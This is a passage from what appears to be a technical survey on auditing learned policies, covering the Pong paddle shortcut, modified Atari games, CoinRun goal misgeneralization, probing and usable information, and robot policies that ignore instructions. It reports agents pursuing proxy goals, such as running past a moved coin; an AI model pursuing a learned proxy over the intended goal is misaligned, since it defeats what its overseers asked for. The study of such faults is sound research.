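| Paddle and ball | 0.999 | 0.50 | 1 |

The two networks differ clearly only in the last column. In ordinary play their scores differ by 0.003, which an auditor could easily mistake for noise.

If the auditor can't alter the game, recordings may contain some useful frames, such as those where the enemy lags behind, but there won't be many. At a correlation of 0.996, the paddle's height accounts for 0.996² = 99.2% of the variance in the ball's height, which leaves only 0.8% to distinguish them. An altered version like LazyEnemy can supply as many of these frames as the auditor needs.

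### Changing the game

LazyEnemy is part of HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 variations on Atari games. The source code of the original games is not public, so HackAtari's developers change the games by overwriting their memory as they run. For LazyEnemy, they found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Their program uses this value to detect when the ball is moving towards the agent, and while it is, resets the enemy's height to what it was one step earlier.

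Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that the best tests make a game easier, because difficulty alone may explain why an agent does worse in a harder game. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, an agent that does worse when all the cars have stopped probably never learned to cross roads in the intended way.

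They checked that the changes make the games easier by testing about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified version for 15. People scored higher on 13 of the modified games, slightly lower on one, and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. The agents' scores dropped sharply on most of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the conventional agent least affected by the changes, lost more than half of its performance on ten of them.

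Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were hardly affected by new colours, but most changes to the rules or to the movement of objects still reduced their performance. The concept-bottleneck agents with decision trees did better than the rest, and their performance fell by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. A readable policy can still rely on the wrong feature until somebody reads it and removes that feature.

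The 15 variations do not show how common such faults are, because Blüml and colleagues chose ones on which most agents did worse. A lower score also does not identify the fault. An agent that fails among stopped cars might rely on cars' movement to decide when to step forward, or its encoder might represent the unfamiliar scene poorly. In Pong, the decision tree had already suggested a specific cause, and the modified game tested it directly.

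Tests of this kind have become much easier to run. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they run on graphics processors and anyone can edit the code. An agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour. In Kangaroo, a platform game, researchers can now move the ladders, which they could not do by overwriting memory. On 15 of the games, agents trained on the normal versions performed worse under most modifications, including simplifications. The researchers warn that some modifications are not fair tests because they change the goal or the best strategy. If a modified game turns bonuses into penalties, for example, an agent that keeps collecting them has not necessarily misunderstood the original game.

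### Sparse networks and causal models of Pong

In 2025, two groups re-examined the Pong shortcut using other kinds of readable model. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) made an ordinary neural network small enough to inspect. They assigned each unit a position on a plane and penalised every connection according to its weight and length, so that training removed most of them. Their Pong agent received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the position and velocity of the ball along each axis. With the penalty, the network had 37 parameters instead of 435 and still won every game.

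The sparse network kept strong connections from the opponent's height. When Soligo and colleagues removed this input and trained new agents, the results varied more between runs, but the agents could still win every game. This is a useful replication in a separate version of Pong with a different type of policy, but it is weaker evidence that sparse networks help discover unknown faults, because the researchers already knew about this one.

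*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) points out that naming the objects does not remove the correlation between them. An agent that reads "enemy height" and "ball height" from a list can still rely on the wrong one. The researchers want agents to use a causal model of what makes each object move. Their program, COMET, detects the objects on the screen and searches for equations that link their positions to cells in the game's memory. It then searches for equations that describe how those cells change, and a language model labels them.

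COMET correctly identified the memory cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed from one human-played game of Pong, about 8,000 steps long. But it also produced a rule in which the ball's vertical speed sets the enemy's speed. In fact, the enemy moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The two speeds match most of the time, and the search for equations favours simple rules, so it picked the wrong one. COMET was designed to avoid misleading correlations, but it still relied on the one between the ball's speed and the enemy's. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the rule for the enemy's movement still holds. They had made such changes by hand to check other parts of the model, but COMET could not yet make them itself.

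### What people still have to supply

A concept-bottleneck agent can use only the concepts its designers provide, so they can cause a missing feature themselves by forgetting a concept the task requires. The omission is at least easy to spot on a short list. Some concepts are hard to express as objects and distances. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, where the straight-line distance to a ghost is a poor predictor of how soon it will arrive.

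Even simple relations can mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is only useful if the player is on the same platform, while in Skiing the relevant point is midway between two flags. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) train small networks to learn what such relations mean in each game. Reward alone isn't enough, because an agent could swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and play just as well, which would make its readable rules false. To prevent this, they have a language model draft a general definition of each relation, and they penalise departures from the draft during training. In versions of the games without enemies, their agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written relations. The language model also writes the rules that use these relations, so the agent still starts from a vocabulary it did not learn.

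*Prism* (2026) uses a bottleneck without a vocabulary. It trains an ordinary agent, sorts the encoder's activations into clusters, and then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. No one has named the clusters, so researchers would have to interpret the encoder again to find out whether cluster 12 stands for the ball or the enemy's paddle.

The object extractor is another weak point. In the Pong experiments, Delfosse and colleagues used software that reads the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. They also trained agents whose extractor missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, and only the Kangaroo scores dropped noticeably. But these errors were random, whereas a vision system might consistently miss the ball in front of a bright background, and an agent could learn to depend on that. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural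 Decision Making* (2026) still gives its agents ready-made lists of objects. A robot in a real building has no game memory to read from, so its object extractor would probably be a neural network that someone would have to audit for missing features and biases.

Behaviour tests have a similar limit, because the tester has to guess what to change. Researchers had been training agents on Pong for about a decade before anyone identified this shortcut, although hiding the enemy is a simple experiment. Testers can rarely try every combination of changes. Showing or hiding each of 20 objects gives 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, before anything moves or changes colour. The parcel robot may pass tests with new carpets, new posters and dimmer corridors and still drive into a closed door when the lamp is lit.

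## Does a failed search show that a feature is absent? The CoinRun agents

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unseen levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, has to reach a coin at the far right, and dies if it hits an obstacle. The coin gives the only reward, so one would expect a trained agent to represent the coin.

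The evidence is mixed on whether CoinRun agents represent the coin. One analysis found a feature that responds to coins. Other researchers found that agents run past a coin that is not in its usual place, and a third group concluded that the agent's latent state does not represent the coin.

### A feature that responds to coins

In 2020, researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. The agent had no memory and received a single 64-by-64-pixel image at each step. Its network had five convolutional layers and two outputs, one for the actor and one for the critic. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

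The researchers used attribution to divide this output among the activations of an earlier layer. If a is the vector of activations in that layer and F is the rest of the network, the critic's estimate is F(a), and the share of unit i is

aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ on the straight line from 0 to a)

The shares add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then used matrix factorisation to group the shares from thousands of images into a few directions. In the third convolutional layer, most of these directions each corresponded to a single kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

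The critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The network apparently mistook the shape for a coin.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels in which the agent died at a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited agent died at one in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore caused about 39% as many extra deaths as invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

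A similar edit raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, but the researchers did not report an edit for the coin. The evidence for a coin feature consists of the attributions, the images that activate the feature most strongly, and the one mistaken shape. The attributions concern the critic rather than the actor.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

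This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization. To separate it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum is over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing. The second is over fixed rules d, which map what is in front of the agent to a move. The weights η give the prior probability of each R or d. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

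They calculated both in a small grid world. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under goal pursuit and 30 under a fixed rule, which favours goal pursuit by a factor of about 8 million. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, which favours a fixed rule by a factor of about 20.

The calculation is impractical in complex environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check, scoring agents on the suspected proxy goal as well as the real goal. If an agent does badly on the real goal but well on the proxy, incompetence is an unlikely explanation.

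Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although Langosco and colleagues caution that the coin may still matter somewhat.

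The actor and critic used the same encoder but learned different proxies. The actor learned to move right, and the critic learned to value the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before it. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

Even so, the agents did not ignore the coin completely. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident in some levels, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. These small effects suggest that the coin influences the actor somewhat, in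 which case it must leave some trace in the network.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. This type of agent can evidently learn to represent the coin, but it has little need to if the coin is always at the end of the level.

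The agent's reliance on location was harder to remove in the cheese maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top-right corner, this reliance persisted until the region was quite large.

### Colour, shape and a third possibility

A search can also fail because the auditor is looking for the wrong feature. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it relied on colour rather than shape.

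Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line in either. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. They conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from an arbitrary choice of channel.

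The choice varied between agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. An agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, so the channel accounts for only part of the choice. A probe for "yellow" could succeed on such an agent without showing that the agent responds only to the red channel.

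Another complication in the original experiment was that the software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. This made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems invisible only about 20% of the time. When a line was invisible, the network had no chance to represent it.

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents, some on two goals in succession, to reach objects with various colours and shapes, then tested which of two objects the agents chose. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share. An auditor who knows only the final task might therefore leave an influential feature off the list.

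### A helper that reads the latent state

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid misgeneralization by asking for help. They trained a weak agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with a moved coin. At each step, the weak agent could let the expert choose the action.

The first methods requested help when the weak agent's action probabilities showed uncertainty. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and few came when it encountered the coin.

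To find out how much better a method could be, Trinh and colleagues used reward to train helper policies on the levels with a moved coin. At each step, a helper decides whether the weak agent or the expert should act. One helper received the raw image, and another only the activations of the weak agent's penultimate layer. The table shows how often each helper called the expert.

| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
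|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's latent state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image called the expert only when the coin was present. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's latent state does not capture whether the coin is present.

This inference is indirect, because the helper was rewarded for collecting coins, not for detecting them. Calling the expert at ledges worked so well that both helpers outperformed every other method, and even the expert acting alone. Training puts little pressure on a helper with such a good strategy to also learn to extract a faint coin signal.

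The call rates also show that the latent state contains some information about the coin, which rules out the most literal reading, that it contains none. The second helper's only input was the latent state, yet it called the expert about half as often when the coin was present. If the coin is present in half of all steps, the mutual information between the coin and the helper's decision is about 0.011 bits, so the latent state must contain at least that much information about the coin. This information may come entirely from ledges and other scenery, but the call rates cannot show whether it does.

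Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, later compared such helpers in 19 environments. In 15 of them, helpers that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. Most of these environments do not involve coins, and even the CoinRun levels differed in difficulty rather than in the coin's position. The advantage of raw observations is therefore common and does not require a missing coin feature. Danesh and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the agents do not acquire useful information about their own uncertainty in an easily extractable form.

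### Why the findings seem to conflict

The agents played different versions of the game. In the 2020 version, the shade of two small squares in the image indicated the agent's velocity. The later version lacks these squares. But the group that moved the coin also ran the 2020 agent in its levels, and that agent ran past the coin too. The missing squares made these levels less familiar to the agent than intended, but the result suggests that a network can have a coin feature and still ignore a moved coin.

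A small invented network shows how this could happen. Suppose that unit a₁ is 1 if a coin is visible, unit a₂ is 1 if the end wall is visible, and the critic's estimate is

F(a) = a₁a₂

In training, the coin and the wall appear together, so a = (1, 1) and F = 1. Attribution gives each unit a share of 0.5, and a researcher would correctly report a coin feature. If the coin is in the middle of the level, a = (1, 0) and F = 0. The coin's share is then zero, and removing the coin doesn't change the critic's output. But a₁ is still 1, so a probe would detect the coin perfectly.

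Attributions for the 2020 agent fit this pattern. The researchers who had moved the coin applied the same tools to their levels and found that the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They found several features that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none that detected coins regardless of context. The shape that the network had mistaken for a coin was also next to a wall.

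The layers also differ. The 2020 analysis found its coin feature in the third convolutional layer, while Trinh and colleagues read the penultimate layer, where the network has nearly finished computing the action. The actor can do well in training by moving right and dodging obstacles, so its later layers can discard information about the coin without hurting training performance. The early layers may detect the coin, with the critic using it mainly in combination with the wall and little information about it reaching the actor's last layers. This is a conjecture because the evidence comes from different networks.

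### The probe that would decide it

For a direct test, researchers could freeze one ordinary CoinRun agent and run it on levels where the coin has been moved. At each sampled moment, they would render the image with and without the coin and record every layer's activations for both. They would then fit a probe to predict from these activations whether the coin is visible, and test it on other levels. The probe would get credit for a pair only if it classified both images correctly.

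Since the two images differ only in the coin, the probe can't succeed by recognising ledges or walls. The comparison should include the usual baselines, especially an encoder trained to detect the coin. If the probe succeeded in the convolutional layers but failed in the penultimate layer, that would support the account above. If it failed in every layer but the encoder succeeded, Trinh and colleagues would be right in a stronger sense than their experiment can show.

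No published study appears to have run this test. The closest evidence comes from the maze network of Mini and colleagues, which often ignored the cheese even though 11 channels halfway through it tracked the cheese's position. In the bilinear version that Oozeer and colleagues trained, a probe detected cheese almost perfectly after the first layer. The early layers of a CoinRun agent therefore probably contain some trace of the coin.

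### Usable information

A neural network rarely destroys information outright. Suppose that a coin is visible (c = 1) or not (c = 0), a wall is visible (w = 1) or not (w = 0), all four combinations are equally common, and a unit computes

z = w + 0.001c

z can be 0, 0.001, 1 or 1.001. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from z whether the coin is visible, so the mutual information between c and z is one bit. But a linear probe for the coin would have an R² of about 0.000001, and rounding z to two decimal places would destroy the information.

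A network can lose information completely. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, c − 2) outputs 0 for every c up to 2, and shrinking an image can erase a thin line. But a network with hundreds of continuous activations will seldom produce exactly the same values for two different images. In the strict sense of mutual information, every CoinRun agent therefore almost certainly contains some information about the coin, so asking whether it is absent is not very useful.

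Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a better question, which is how much of the information a particular reader can use. Their measure depends on a set V of predictors available to that reader:

H_V(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | z) for any predictor f in V

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The difference I_V is the usable information about Y in Z.

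Suppose a coin is visible exactly when one of two units is on and the other is off, and all four combinations are equally common. The best linear classifier assigns a probability of 50% to every case, so H_V(Y | Z) is 1 bit and the usable information is 0. A small neural network can classify every case correctly, which gives a usable information of 1 bit. If the next layer computes |z₁ − z₂|, a linear classifier applied to that layer also has 1 bit of usable information. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, even though mutual information cannot.

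If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that two representations are then equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss, however complicated the conversion. For linear prediction with squared error, usable information is R², apart from a scaling factor. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this form to measure what text adds to a forecast.

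Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. For a linear predictor, the upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

For a policy, the most relevant set V consists of the functions that the head could compute. A feature is missing if there is little or no usable information about it for that set. In the 2020 agent, the head after the third convolutional layer has two more convolutional layers and several fully connected ones. A linear probe is much weaker, so its failure would not show that the coin is unavailable to the head.

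Only one linear layer separates the penultimate layer from the action probabilities, so a linear probe is a good match there. But even if the probe failed to find the coin, the actor might still have used it. An earlier layer could have converted "coin on the ledge above" into "jump", and later layers would then not have to represent the coin.

### How probes miss features

The choice of layer matters in other agents too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* (2026) probed a language model that acts as an agent in a grid. Before the model reasoned about a move, its activations encoded more of its surroundings and longer plans, while after reasoning they mostly encoded the next action. Someone who probed only the later activations could have concluded that the model had no long plan.

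In the same project, probes that were small neural networks reconstructed the contents of the grid with about 70% accuracy, compared with about 39% for linear probes.

Unsupervised methods can miss features that a supervised probe finds. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained Pong agents with separate networks for the actor and the critic, and searched both networks for the value of the current state. Their unsupervised method found it in the critic's network but not in the actor's, where only a supervised probe found it.

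Searching for one channel per object can also fail. In the Heist agent of *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the blue key strongly affects behaviour but has no channel of its own.

The choice of images can hide a feature from both probes and matrix factorisation. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin always appears with the end wall and never in the left half of the image. As with the ball and the enemy's paddle in Pong, a probe fitted on these levels may rely mainly on the wall and then fail when the coin moves. Matrix factorisation keeps only the strongest directions in the images it receives. If the coin matters less to the critic in levels with a moved coin, the coin's direction may be left out even though the network still computes it.

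A feature may also be hard to recognise because the agent's training lacked variety. The researchers who analysed the 2020 agent trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, then judged whether eight features in each were interpretable. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. Yet the agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels, so they must have computed something that worked. The judgements were subjective and the two researchers often disagreed, but the contrast is large.

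### How much a failed search should count

A failed search is stronger evidence that a feature is absent if the search was likely to find the feature when present. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a layer encodes the coin, and the probe never reports a coin feature that does not exist. If the probe would detect an existing feature 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. If it would detect one only 40% of the time, the probability is still 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38%.

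An auditor can use CoinRun to estimate a probe's detection rate. Agents trained with randomly placed coins go to the coin wherever it is, so their networks must encode it. The auditor can train ten such agents and fit the same probe to the same layer in each. If the probe finds the coin in nine of them, its failure on an ordinary agent is good evidence that the layer contains no comparable coin feature. The probe could still miss a weaker coin feature, such as one that raises the share of coins collected by only a few percentage points.

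## Does a policy use what can be decoded from it? Evidence from robot policies

A policy can encode a feature without using it, so a successful probe does not show that the feature affects the policy's behavior. Robot policies that follow instructions are well suited to studying this, because an experimenter can change one word of the instruction, leave the scene unchanged, and see whether the robot reaches for a different object.

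### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model usually combines a vision-language model, which was first trained on images and text, with an action expert, a network that produces the movements. The vision-language model cuts each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a vector called a token. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) writes the input as a single sequence of image tokens followed by instruction tokens. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The action expert adds tokens for the upcoming movements, and attention updates these with information from the image and instruction tokens.

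Most of the studies below examine π0.5, which has about three billion parameters and generates movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers A in place of the movements. The action expert predicts a velocity v, the direction in which these numbers should change, and the model takes a small step of size δ:

A_new = A + δv

Several such steps turn the noise into a chunk of, say, ten movements. The robot carries out the first five, takes new images and starts again. OpenVLA-OFT, which has seven billion parameters, skips the repeated steps. A small head converts the last layer's action tokens into eight movements of seven numbers each.

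A probe can read any of these tokens in any layer. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), for example, records the activations of every layer of π0.5 and the true value of the feature at each step, then fits a linear probe to predict that value from the activations. The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. A probe for the requested object will almost certainly succeed on the instruction tokens, because they contain the object's name. Success on the action tokens would show that this information has reached the part of the network that moves the arm.

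### Tasks that hardly require the instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without giving it any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. Each scene in the training data nearly always came with the same task, so the images alone were almost enough to identify it.

Information theory explains why training does not correct this. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a,

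I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every scene has only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and the model can fit the demonstrations without using the words. If ten instructions are equally common in each scene, it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks with four parts. In three of them, each scene has one task, and the model succeeded in 86.0 to 99.6% of trials without instructions. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and the model succeeded in 9.8% of trials without instructions and 97.4% with them. A policy that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would succeed in about 10%.

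These results show what the tasks require, but a policy trained with instructions might rely on them even when it doesn't need them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore withheld the instruction from trained policies. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the older π0. The policies differ in how much they depend on language, although some of the drop may occur because an empty instruction is unfamiliar.

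A different but valid instruction avoids that problem. Fang and colleagues assigned 50 new tasks to familiar LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object of the scene's original task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. Removing the original object from one group of scenes raised the three policies' average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%. The instruction did influence the policies, but the familiar object often influenced them more.

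*Encoded but Not in Control* combines such a test with probes. After the researchers changed the requested object, π0.5 went for the new one in 13.0% of simulated trials and the original in 86.5%. On a real robot, the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%. Yet a linear probe on π0.5's instruction tokens identified the new object almost perfectly.

This probe read an average over the tokens where the object's name had entered the network, so its success shows only that later layers had not erased the name. To measure something closer to the robot's actions, the researchers also applied the model's output layer to the action expert's intermediate activations. They found that naming another object changed the predicted movements, but not enough, or in the right direction, to redirect the arm.

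*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a similar gap. Linear probes identified with over 99% accuracy what kind of instruction five models had received, such as a correct one or one naming the wrong object. But when told not to perform a task, π0.5 performed it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The paper also shows that the instruction tokens can control behaviour. When no instruction was given, editing the activations at the instruction tokens' positions restored the right goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

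### Following an object that has moved

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studied what happens when an object is no longer where it was in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six policies on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one condition, the requested object swapped places with another object and the instruction stayed the same. In the other, the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object, which had been somewhere else in training. The table gives the share of trials by where the gripper first closed.

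| Policy | Objects swapped: closes on requested object | Objects swapped: closes at its old place | New request: closes at place of scene's usual task | New request: closes at requested object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 100% | 2% | 96% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
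| π0.5 | 21% | 61% | 18% | 79% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take a scene shortcut, in which the arm performs the scene's usual task whatever the instruction. The other three mostly take an instruction shortcut, in which the arm goes to where the named object stood in training. Swapping the objects can't distinguish the shortcuts, because the arm goes to the same place under both. The same ambiguity may partly explain why π0.5 appeared to follow the scene in *Encoded but Not in Control*. If the original object stands where the newly requested one stood in training, a policy that reaches for the original object could be using either shortcut.

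π0.5 was the only policy that ever reached a moved object, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could still locate objects by name. They measured how much attention the tokens of the object's name paid to the image patches showing the object. For π0.5, this was 6.4 times the average over the image. For four of the other policies, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. The information about the object's new location therefore seemed to be present in π0.5, even though the arm usually went elsewhere.

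To test whether π0.5 uses this information, they blocked attention along one of two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction itself. If π0.5 did not use the object's location, blocking the grounding pathway would make no difference. If the direct pathway caused the shortcut, blocking it would make the arm reach the moved object more often.

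Reaches did not count in this test if the object had landed in another task's usual place, since the policy might have learned to send the arm there regardless of the object. With neither pathway blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced this to 0, blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64, and blocking both reduced it to 4. π0.5 therefore uses the object's location, but the direct pathway usually overrides it. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked, so an auditor who tested only those scenes would have concluded that this pathway hardly mattered.

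Zhang and colleagues then turned the two cuts into a correction. Let v_g be the change in velocity that the grounding pathway causes, and v_d the change that the direct pathway causes. At each step they replaced v with

v + 5v_g − v_d

On ten tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly using starting positions they also used in the evaluation, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

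The results for single objects show that one policy can have two different faults. π0.5 never reached the moved milk in 50 trials, but with the correction it did so in 46, so the necessary information was already present. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce. The sauce's name drew little more attention to the sauce than other names did, and the grounding pathway did not reliably point towards it. The two failures look the same in behaviour, but the sauce's location seems to be a missing feature, while the milk's location was present but overridden.

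Strengthening the instruction's overall influence can make the policy reach for the wrong object more often. Fang and colleagues proposed amplifying the difference between the policy's actions with and without the instruction, which increases the influence of both pathways at once. When Zhang and colleagues tried this method after moving the objects, reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm went instead to the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

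Blocking attention is an artificial intervention, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) cautions against equating the resulting failures with those that occur naturally in new situations. But comparing representations is no substitute for intervening. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that, for directional words in a model called GR00T N1.7, the arrangement of the activations and their effect on the action supported different conclusions.

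### How body position reaches the action

Many robot policies also receive the position of the arm, gripper and base as input. A probe can therefore usually decode these positions, and its score is weak evidence of whether the policy needs them.

In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of π0.5 that received the position data through different parts of the network. On 45 simulated tasks, a version without the data succeeded 54.6% of the time, and five versions with the current position succeeded 55.7 to 57.7% of the time. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

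To trace the influence of the data, they ran each version twice in 180 situations, once with the position data and once with it switched off. The images, the instruction and the starting noise were the same both times. They then compared two differences:

c = action with position data − action without it

r = expert's action − action without position data

The cosine of the angle between c and r is 1 if the data moves the action straight towards the expert's action, and 0 if it moves the action at right angles to that direction. For example, if the action is (0, 0) without the data and (1, 1) with it, and the expert's action is (4, 0), the cosine is 0.71.

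When the current position went directly to the action expert, the average cosine was 0.08. With the last eight positions, the cosine rose to 0.27, and success on 20 longer tasks rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. A version that received eight copies of the current position succeeded only 30.8% of the time, so most of the improvement came from information about how the position changed.

When the data entered through the vision-language model, it changed which image patches the instruction tokens attended to, but a longer history did not improve success on these tasks (34.4% with one position and 33.8% with eight). Most of the comparisons rest on one training run per version, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, the data's influence clearly depended on where and when it entered the policy, and a high probe score would not have shown this.

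### Similar probe scores, very different success

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of probe scores that fail to track success, although in a planner and not a policy network. The planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal as latent states. It predicts where many candidate action sequences would lead and chooses the one whose predicted latent state is closest to the goal's.

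Four versions of the system differed only in their additional training objectives. On a block-pushing task, the R² of probes for the state and actions differed by at most 0.03 between versions, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

Suppose, for example, that a latent state consists of the distance to the target in centimetres and a number for the lighting, and the goal's latent state is (0, 0). One plan ends 1 cm from the target in changed lighting, at (1, 5), and another ends 4 cm away in unchanged lighting, at (4, 0). Their squared latent distances to the goal are 26 and 16, so the planner chooses the second plan, even though it ends farther from the target. A linear probe would still read the distance to the target perfectly, because it can give the lighting a weight of zero.

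To measure this problem, Wang and colleagues ranked 64 candidate plans by their distance to the goal in the latent space and by their real outcome in the simulator. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for the least successful version and 0.41 to 0.42 for the other three. These correlations explain the differences in success better than the probe scores do, but not fully. One version with a correlation of 0.42 succeeded 64.0% of the time, less often than the best version, whose correlation was 0.41. The researchers trained each version only once, for a single pass through the data, and with longer training the gap between the weakest and the best version largely closed.

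The example applies only partly to policies. A policy's head can learn to ignore the lighting, as a probe does, whereas this planner has to use plain distance. In both cases, though, the probe learns its own weights, and the part of the system that acts may use different ones.

### Probing for what an action will do

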